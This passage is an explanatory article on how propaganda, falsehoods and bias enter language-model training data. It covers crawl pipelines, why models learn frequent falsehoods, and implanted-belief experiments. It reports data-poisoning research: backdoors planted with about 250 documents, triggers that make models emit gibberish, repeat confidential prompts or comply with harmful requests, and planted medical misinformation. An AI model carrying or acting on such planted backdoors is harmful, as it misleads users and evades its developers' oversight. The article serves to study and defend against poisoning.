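# Propaganda, false claims and bias in the training data of language models

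## How does text from the public web get into a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Almost all of a model's information about the world comes from its training corpus, the collection of text it learns from, and most of a typical corpus comes from the public web. The web contains propaganda, hoaxes, honest mistakes and old prejudices, and some of this ends up in the models.

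Propaganda, false claims and bias can enter a language model's training data in several ways. Crawlers copy enormous numbers of ordinary web pages, and developers add encyclopaedias that anyone can edit, especially Wikipedia. Late in training, people write example answers and rate the model's attempts, so their errors and leanings also affect the model. People sometimes plant such material on purpose, but often nobody has noticed it.

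Outsiders can examine only part of this process, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, these companies usually disclose a cutoff date, a token count or the main sources, but keep the detailed composition private. Many other developers let anyone download a finished model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the weights reveal little about the training text. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, complain that most such releases document little about the training beyond a total token count.

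Much of the evidence comes from open corpora, which anyone can download and search. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) deliberately copied existing practice when it built one such corpus, Dolma, so that researchers could use it to indirectly study the models that companies develop privately. Open corpora are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the companies' training data, though nobody outside the companies can check how close the match is.

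### Tokens and prediction

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer splits all the text into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks or digits. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models whose tokenizer has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and can turn any text into a sequence of them.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats one exercise trillions of times. The model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the document. The score used in training measures only how well the model predicts the document, not whether the document is true. If a page says "The capital of Australia is Sydney", training on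 the last word makes the model more likely to predict "Sydney", just as training on a correct page makes it more likely to predict "Canberra".

So a great deal depends on which documents are there, and how often.

### One page's route into a corpus

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step a web page goes through to enter Dolma 3, the successor to the original Dolma and the corpus for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. One such page might be an article on a small news site, surrounded by a menu, advertisements and readers' comments.

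First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to copy the page. Most open corpora rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages maintained by a nonprofit of the same name. Site owners can keep their pages out of it, for instance by using a small file to ask crawlers to stay away. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 of the archive's periodic snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Together these held 252.6 billion documents.

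The crawler saves HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. An extraction program then removes the code, menu and boilerplate and keeps the running text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that most reader comments are kept along with the article, but the content of automated advertisements never reaches the plain text.

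The pipeline then applies crude rules. It drops the article if its address is on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, or if the text is very short, very long or very repetitive, has too many symbols or too few letters, or contains stock spam phrases. A small classifier estimates the language, and the pipeline keeps only English. These rules cut the collection to 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the original.

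Ettinger and colleagues then deleted exact duplicates, which made up 67% of the remaining pool. If a thousand sites carry an article and the extracted text is identical on all of them, this step keeps one copy. Next, they searched for near-duplicates, such as the same text on several sites under different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version from each group. Finally, they removed long passages that recurred across documents, leaving at least one instance of each. This left 9.7 billion documents.

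The next step is the first that resembles a judgement of quality. A classifier scores each document by how closely it resembles a set of good examples. Ettinger and colleagues chose collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They used ordinary web text as the bad examples. The score reflects how a document is written, so a clear, well-organised falsehood can score as high as a true document written in the same way.

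A second classifier sorts the documents into 24 topics, including politics, adult content, and science and technology. Each topic has 20 quality bands, so our news article now sits in one of 480 bins, and the developers must decide how heavily to draw on each. To weight the topics, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of topics, tested them on a set of benchmarks, and fitted a statistical model to predict which blend would score best. The resulting blend gave science, mathematics and software a far larger share than they have on the web. Within each topic, they drew more heavily on the higher-quality bands. Their example leaves out the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times.

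A page about an election gets more or less weight in the training mixture depending on how pages like it affect scores on tests that lean towards science, medicine, mathematics and code. No one checks the page's claims at any step. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mixture, roughly one for every eighty in the crawl, though a good part of the documents left out were copies of pages that were included.

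### What the corpora consist of

The finished Dolma 3 mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues give its composition as follows.

| Source | Tokens available (billions) | Tokens in the mixture (billions) | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 137 | 409 | 6.89% |
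| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 | 152 | 2.56% |
| Research papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% |

Other open corpora also consist mostly of web text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a smaller mixture of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it from the web. The web's share is even higher when measured by number of documents. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two corpora that many other projects build on.

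Developers can do without most of this. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, which its developers gathered from individual sources such as open textbooks, patents, code, transcripts of YouTube videos and official copies of Wikipedia. They took web pages from Common Crawl only if the pages carried an open licence, and checked the thousand largest sites by hand. Developers can also buy text. Droste and colleagues licensed an archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade journals, which supplied 1.3% of the data for the first phase of their training.

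### Why Wikipedia counts for more than its size

In many corpora, developers draw on Wikipedia far more heavily than its share of 0.04 per cent would suggest. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) reports that Wikipedia appears in nearly every major training corpus and that most of these corpora give it extra weight.

If Liu and colleagues had sampled every source in proportion to its size, 97.3% of their training data would have been unfiltered web text. Instead, they tried 13 sets of weights in small training runs and chose a weight of 8 for Wikipedia, books and academic papers. English web pages got a weight of 4, 1 or 0, depending on a score for educational value, so pages with the lowest score were left out. A sentence in Wikipedia therefore comes up in training twice as often as the same sentence on a web page with a weight of 4, and eight times as often as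 on one with a weight of 1.

One reason for this is that some sources improve test results. Ai2 included Wikipedia in the original Dolma because it improved the models' performance on school-level science. Another reason is that good text is scarce. *The Common Pile v0.1* cites research suggesting that a model can gain more from repeated good text than from new poor text, so its developers let sources recur up to six times in a run of a trillion tokens. They set the repetition rate for large sources by experiment, but assumed that the small ones were high quality. When a favoured source is repeated, any mistakes in it are repeated too.

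Not every training mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight. *OPEN-1B* has no separate Wikipedia source and shows no document to the model twice. Dolma 3 seems to be another exception, since its main mixture includes only part of the available Wikipedia text but repeats the code about three times. Ettinger and colleagues reasoned that a small source makes little difference among trillions of tokens and is more useful later. They followed pretraining with a shorter stage, called midtraining, of 100 billion carefully chosen tokens. For that stage they had another language model write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, which made up 3% of the tokens, about seventy times Wikipedia's share of the main mixture. Nvidia also waits until late in training to emphasize Wikipedia. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes three phases of pretraining, of which the last two rely mainly on high-quality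 datasets such as Wikipedia.

Machine rewriting of training text makes it harder to count how much a model has learned from each source. Droste and colleagues made five training passes over a collection that included "Wikipedia-style rewrites" of encyclopaedic text. For Olmo 3's midtraining, a model turned posts and comments from academically minded Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. A commenter's claim can therefore become the correct answer to a question that no longer identifies the commenter or the forum.

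### From text predictor to chatbot

After pretraining, a model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers teach it to answer them through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for the model to imitate, typically requests paired with good replies. The model is still trained to predict the next token.

The next stage is preference training. People or other models label the better of two answers to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. Ettinger and colleagues added a final round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a program rewards the successful ones. This works much better for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, than for history or politics.

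Our news article is not used directly in these stages. What the model learned from it can still appear in an answer, or the later training may hide it. The people who choose the examples and rate the answers influence the model far more than the amount of text they handle would suggest.

### Training and retrieval

Many chatbots can also look things up, which is called retrieval. While answering, the system searches the web or a database and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's question. The model then writes its reply from them. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, and the passages are not kept for the next question.

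A false statement may look the same to a user whether it came from the model's training data or from a text the model has just retrieved. But developers treat training and retrieval as separate uses of a text. Liu and colleagues, for example, sort their datasets by level of permission. One level allows developers to train a public model on a dataset but forbids a search system from showing users passages from it. Their collection of Japanese news stories, which contains 12.5 billion tokens, has this level of permission.

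Retrieved text is easier to remove than text the model was trained on. If a chatbot keeps retrieving pages from a propaganda site, the operator can block the site, and the next answer won't use it. Blocking doesn't undo what the model has already learned from such pages, because the model holds no separate copy of them to delete. Their effect is spread across billions of weights and mixed with the effect of everything else in the training data. Further training may weaken a learned claim, but Graf and colleagues warn that undoing planted material from pretraining may require retraining the model from scratch.

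Dates can help show whether a claim came from training data or retrieval. Dolma 3's web pages stop at the end of 2024, so if a system built on it repeats a story that first appeared in the summer of 2025, the web crawl cannot be the source and retrieval is the likely one. Cutoffs also preserve old errors. The corpus's dedicated copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so it still contains any mistakes that were in the encyclopaedia that month, even if editors have since corrected them.

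### Planted, persuasive and unintended material

None of the steps in the pipeline takes account of why somebody wrote a page. Anyone who wants to repair the damage has to.

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change what a model does. Graf and colleagues study an attacker who does this by posting automated comments on other people's websites. Such an attacker may want the model to pass on a claim or recommend a product to its users, or may want to make the model worse. Because the attacker follows a method, the attack may leave a pattern that can be looked for, such as the same wording in unlikely places or a burst of new accounts.

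Far more material is written for human readers and gets into the corpus only because crawlers copy whatever they can reach. For example, a government newspaper publishes the government's version of a war for readers at home and abroad, and that version ends up in the training data. The sources of such material are often well known, but it is hard to decide what to do about them because the same newspaper also prints football results and the text of new laws.

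These two cases can overlap, because the same text can be written for both human readers and language models. Brazilek and colleagues studied volunteers who had made 125 edits to add material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as fast-food chains. The edits are factual, cite sources, follow Wikipedia's rules and appear to be written for its readers. But the researchers, one of whom belongs to the volunteers' group, recommend such editing to campaigners as a cheap way to shape language models.

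Prejudice usually gets into training data without anyone campaigning to put it there. If millions of ordinary pages call the doctor "he" and the nurse "she", a model that predicts text well will learn to expect those pronouns, even though each page may be accurate about the person it describes. Banning an account, blocking a site or deleting any one page would not remove the pattern, because it is spread across so many pages.

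## How does a model come to repeat a false claim it was trained on?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so a claim that appears often in the corpus becomes likely in the model's output, whether or not it is true. The quantity that training tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss. For a document of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

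Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model assigned to the second token given the first. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added grows large as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose ten passages in a corpus contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and seven continue with "Sydney" and three with "Canberra". If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of q and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss on that word is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that gave "Sydney" only 10% would be much closer to the truth, but its loss would be 1.64. With q at 0.7, a chatbot that picks words in proportion to their probabilities would answer "Sydney" seven times in ten, and one that always picks the most likely word would answer "Sydney" every time.

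This assumes that the ten passages look the same up to the missing word, but they rarely do. Suppose six come from a forum for joke answers and four from reference works, and the earlier text makes clear which is which.

| What the earlier text reveals | Passages with "Sydney" | Passages with "Canberra" | Best prediction for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| A joke forum | 6 | 0 | 100% |
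| A reference work | 1 | 3 | 25% |

Using these clues reduces the average loss from 0.61 to 0.22, so training favours a model that uses them. The model only has to predict what each kind of source would say, whether or not that source is right, and it may give different answers to the same question depending on the wording around it.

Some evidence suggests that falsehoods cluster in this way. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses news articles in which annotators labelled each event as true or false. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. The test is indirect because the labels follow what the article says about the event, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place counts as containing a false event.

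### Where frequency is not the whole story

Models sometimes favour the truth even when it is no more common than the error. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would favour the correct solution half the time. The smallest models, with up to 26 million weights, did no better, but a model with 86 million weights favoured the correct solution 59.0% of the time when the errors were random.

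Models probably learn correct answers more easily than random errors because correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules, so a model that learns the rules can predict all of them. Random errors have nothing in common, so the model has to learn them one by one. But the claims in propaganda and conspiracy theories support each other across many documents, and the paper gives internally consistent errors as an example of where truth might lose its advantage.

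A model may also learn what sounds true rather than what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt contains obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, so more training did not steadily improve their judgement.

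Models also make false claims that nobody wrote. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the training objective would lead to errors even if the corpus contained none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a minimum rate of invented facts for models whose probabilities match the frequencies in text. If a chatbot states the wrong birthday for a little-known researcher, it may have made up a plausible date. A false answer is therefore weak evidence that the corpus contained the same false claim.

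### How facts build up and fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured what a model gains from a single document. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an earlier family of Ai2 models, on the usual data, but added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The model could not have learned about these anywhere else. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps (updates of the model's weights), either in identical form or in a new paraphrase each time.

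After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right phrase in 1,800 test sentences. Some of these repeated a sentence from a passage, some paraphrased one, and others required the model to combine information from several sentences. The probability rose soon after each exposure, most for the repeated sentences and least for those that combined information. It then fell as the model trained on other text. The model forgot quickly at first and then more slowly, losing about as much of the gain between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 10 and 100.

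To learn a fact, a model therefore has to see it again before losing what it gained from the last exposure. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which a model never learns a fact, however long training lasts. They estimated it by extending the forgetting curves, and they expect it to differ between kinds of fact. The threshold would explain why models know popular facts well and obscure ones badly, and it should apply to falsehoods too. A model would probably forget a hoax that appears on two obscure pages but retain a popular myth that it sees often.

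Ten identical copies raised the probabilities more than ten paraphrases at first, but the model also forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two had led to similar gains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe a starker difference between identical and varied text from their earlier work with invented biographies. When a person's details always appeared in the same six sentences in the same order, the model could complete the sentences but could answer almost no questions about the person. Models trained on varied versions of the biographies could answer such questions.

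Deduplication removes most copies of a widely reprinted press release, but it leaves in most versions of a rumour that a thousand people have retold in their own words. Varied wording also helps a model use a claim when someone asks about it.

### Do models learn less from unreliable sources?

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary training can lead a model to give less weight to a source that has often been wrong, much as a careful reader does. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on questions about famous people, but replaced each name with a random string. Separate "definitions" linked the strings to names, for example by stating that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with one tag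 always agreed with the answers in the training data, and definitions with the other never did.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, without any questions, and tested what it had learned. It answered questions more accurately about strings whose definitions carried the reliable tag. This second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned from tagged definitions.

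The model only partly discounted the unreliable definitions. Even in the first stage, they made its answers slightly worse, although they contradicted all the answers it was training on. In another version, the good tag occasionally marked a false definition, and the bad tag a true one. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its rare false definitions more than the bad tag's rare true ones. If pretraining works the same way, a false statement will do more damage on a usually accurate site than on a site full of hoaxes.

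It is unclear how far this applies to real corpora. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data, and they could not fully explain the effect. The effect was stronger in larger models, which suggests it may matter more in today's systems. It was weaker when each training step used more examples. In one test, the model even learned more from a new tag than from the reliable one.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger effect from labelling sources, but their experiment was about usefulness rather than truth. An eighth of their training text was biographies whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, each appearing so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. The junk reduced the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography,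 the junk reduced it only by a factor of 2.

The model had apparently learned which documents were worth memorising without any explanation of what the token meant. The useful documents differed from the junk in how often their facts recurred, not in their accuracy, so a propaganda site that keeps retelling the same few stories could look just as useful.

Developers can supply real labels too. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary one while using a third less data. After training, it scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense questions when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6%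 when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the model did just as well on average. The names had helped mainly by showing which documents came from the same site. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources, or may just organise the material better without any measure of its quality. They did not test whether the model learned fewer false claims.

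Later work casts doubt on such labels as a general remedy. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels placed before the text sped up training, but coarse ones made no noticeable difference. Giving the model both the web address and a detailed quality score brought no lasting gain. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) showed, in artificial languages, that labels can make a model worse at working out the hidden properties of a text from a short extract. That could be a drawback in a chatbot, since users often type only a sentence or two, without a label.

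Models have trouble discounting unreliable sources even when the prompt includes both the text and its origin. *The SMeL Test* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received a reliable and an unreliable source and had to write a summary that ignored the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model may judge correctly that a source is unreliable and still fail to discount it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points to research that distinguishes this failure from misjudging the source's reliability.

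### How firmly do models hold implanted claims?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on false claims to see how far the effects would spread. They tested 24 claims, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they had another language model write 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

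Researchers have used the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. To measure it, they gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They then had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

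Most of the claims survived all this, except for some of the most absurd ones. When the researchers instead put a claim in the prompt of a model they had not altered, it also affected the model's work on related tasks, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. Extra reasoning did not help much either. Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning, even when told to look for contradictions.

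More plausible claims were easier to implant. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained around 60% of the variation in success on most tests. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law in physics problems, but could still identify the law as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly increased the claim's influence on indirect ones. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. This need not contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because their tags had a record of being right or wrong in the training data, whereas the institutions' names only looked authoritative.

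*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compares the same kind of training with a method that uses fewer resources, in which a single model learns to accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. The two methods had similar effects on some indirect questions, but models were more likely to maintain claims implanted through documents when a user challenged them. The researchers also translated the models' internal activity into words. Terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the original model processed a false claim, but much less in a model trained on documents asserting it, which suggests that the trained model was not just pretending to accept the claim.

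They also noticed that models trained on documents about one false claim became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

These experiments show what training can do under favourable conditions. In each of Slocum and colleagues' runs, half of the documents promoted the same claim, and they came at the end of training, so little training followed that could weaken their effect. In a pretraining corpus, a false claim is usually scattered among trillions of tokens about other things.

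### What if the document says the claim is false?

Slocum and colleagues also added warnings to their documents. Some began with a short note that the content was false, and others with a longer introduction explaining which parts were wrong. The warnings weakened the implanted claim only when it was egregiously false. The model learned more plausible false claims about as well as it did without the warnings.

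The loss formula helps explain this. A warning takes up a few tokens, but the model is also trained to predict the hundreds that follow, and training on each one makes it more likely to produce the false account. A model could learn to produce the account only after such a warning, but nothing forces it to.

Wording that directly denies a claim has some effect on what a model learns. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as their two tags. The model learned more from the "is" statements when they asked it directly who a string referred to, but not when they asked about details such as the country where the person had lived.

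This is a problem for pages that reproduce a hoax in full under a banner saying it is disputed, especially since text extraction may remove the banner. An ordinary fact-check argues against the claim throughout and usually gives the correct answer, so the experiment with warnings doesn't show that fact-checks spread the claims they examine.

### Data voids

A model is more likely to repeat a false claim about a data void, a subject on which few reliable pages exist, because little in the training data contradicts the claim. If ten pages in a corpus say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a thousand others say Canberra, the prediction with the lowest loss gives "Sydney" a probability of about 1%. If those ten pages instead make a false claim about a minor official whom nobody else has written about, the prediction with the lowest loss gives the false claim a probability of 100%.

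A model may retain only the false version of a claim even when its training data includes accurate pages. This can happen if the true version appears so rarely that the model forgets it between exposures, while the false version keeps recurring. This follows from the account by Chang and colleagues, though they did not test competing claims.

Slocum and colleagues tested this more directly. Some of their false claims were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, so the model's earlier training could not have contradicted them. They implanted 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate these claims from true statements. The probe missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about recent events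 before it, but caught most of the others.

The plausibility of the false claims may be another reason, besides the lack of competing text. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and their false versions often said that the event had not happened. Those versions were plausible, and the original model already tended to agree with them. Real data voids often combine the two conditions, since an invented detail about an obscure person or a recent event can be both uncontested and easy to accept.

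The same arithmetic applies to adding accurate pages. Ten about the minor official would reduce the false claim's share from 100% to 50%, while ten about Australia's capital would barely change the prediction.

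## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

An attacker may need to plant either a fixed number of documents to change what a model says, however large the corpus is, or a fixed share of the corpus. Poisoning 0.1% of Dolma 3 would take 5.9 billion tokens, more than all the Wikipedia text its developers had available.

A few hundred documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Nobody has shown the same for shifting a model's beliefs about a subject that many other pages discuss.

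### Four attacks at the same poison rate

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether planted material would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted conversations made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless answers and gave them preference training.

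In the denial-of-service attack, the model learned to answer with gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. After all the later training, the trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and without it the model behaved normally. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions, also survived the later training, but one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues suggest that complying with harmful requests takes more examples to learn.

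The remaining attack, belief manipulation, had no trigger. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as the heights of Mont Blanc and Mount Everest. The planted conversations always favoured one product in a pair or the wrong answer to a factual comparison. For each pair, the researchers trained the model on 40 questions and kept 10 others for testing. After the later training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One model with 7 billion weights stated that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

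But this was a lot of planted text for each question. Divided evenly among the 4,000 training questions, the 100 million planted tokens come to about 25,000 per question. Each question and answer was only a few sentences long, so the model must have seen most of them hundreds of times.

Zhang and colleagues tried poison rates below 0.1% only for denial-of-service, their most effective attack. It still clearly worked at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. They tested belief manipulation only at 0.1%, so the lower figure does not apply to it. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so a lower rate also meant fewer planted tokens, and the experiment couldn't show whether the rate or the number of tokens mattered.

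### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the corpus by changing the size of the corpus while keeping the number fixed. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power well. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. In each of these eight set-ups, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and trained three models for each number, 72 in total.

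The attack was again denial-of-service. Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training.

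The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The poison rate therefore depended on the length of the run:

| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, half the usual text | 6 | 0.007% |
| 600 million weights | 12 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion weights | 40 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion weights | 140 | 0.0003% |
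| 13 billion weights | 260 | 0.00016% |

The rate in the last row is more than 40 times lower than in the first, but the attack worked about as well. The backdoor also began to work after the model had seen about the same number of planted documents, whatever the size of the run.

This is surprising because Chang and colleagues found that models forget facts between exposures, and the planted documents in the largest run were about a billion tokens apart on average. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may compensate for the extra clean text. The planted text may also keep its effect because the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the model never trains on a different continuation of it.

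To check that the result was not limited to gibberish, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. The attack took more examples when many came in the same training step, perhaps because the effect depends on the number of separate updates.

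These runs were short by current standards. The largest used less than a twentieth as many tokens as the Dolma 3 mixture contains. If the pattern continued at the scale of Dolma 3, an attacker would need a poison rate of only 0.000007%.

### What fine-tuning and further training do to a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. By the formula they fitted, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples to succeed 80% of the time in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

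The number needed varies by model and method, however. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%, across the same range of dataset sizes. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, also made a large difference. Reducing it to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

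Backdoors can also fade. When the researchers continued to pretrain the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the triggers gradually worked less often. How quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed in the planted text, but they had too few cases to explain why. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

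Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues treated answering in German as a stand-in for malicious behaviour and trained the models to reply in English to questions in German. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. They did not put the models with 250 planted documents through a realistic version of this later training, so it is unknown whether that backdoor would survive in a finished chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' similar attack did survive, but it used about a million planted tokens.

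More complicated backdoors seem to need more text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on models that act as agents. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after all later training. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on no more than 1.4% of prompts. These figures come from single training runs, but they make it unlikely that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

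### Medical falsehoods

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues tested false claims that need no trigger. They worked on the team of Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone who is concerned about medical models trained on unverified web text. They had a language model write medical misinformation and planted it in The Pile, an open training corpus that includes medical research.

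Researchers generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one experiment, they replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that rate, though this share includes any errors the model would have made without the planted articles. The poisoned models also produced more harmful text on medical subjects that the misinformation had not targeted.

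The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes in its summary of the study. Souly and colleagues found a similar result in a poisoned Pythia model, which scored within one percentage point of the original on each of seven standard tests. Benchmarks cover a broad range of knowledge and skills, so a model can score just as well on them while giving worse advice about vaccines.

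Poisoning can also make a model worse in general, which is different from changing it in a targeted way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models at relatively high poison rates and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison rate and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. Doubling the poison rate therefore doubles the increase if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. A model could have a working backdoor without being noticeably worse at predicting clean text.

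Alber and colleagues also tried to catch false medical claims after the model had made them. They checked its output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and about four in five of the responses it flagged were harmful. This method works without finding the planted articles, but it needs a reliable database of the subject. Medicine has such databases, but the causes of a war or the conduct of an election are much harder to reduce to a list of agreed relationships.

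### Why a backdoor needs less text than a belief shift

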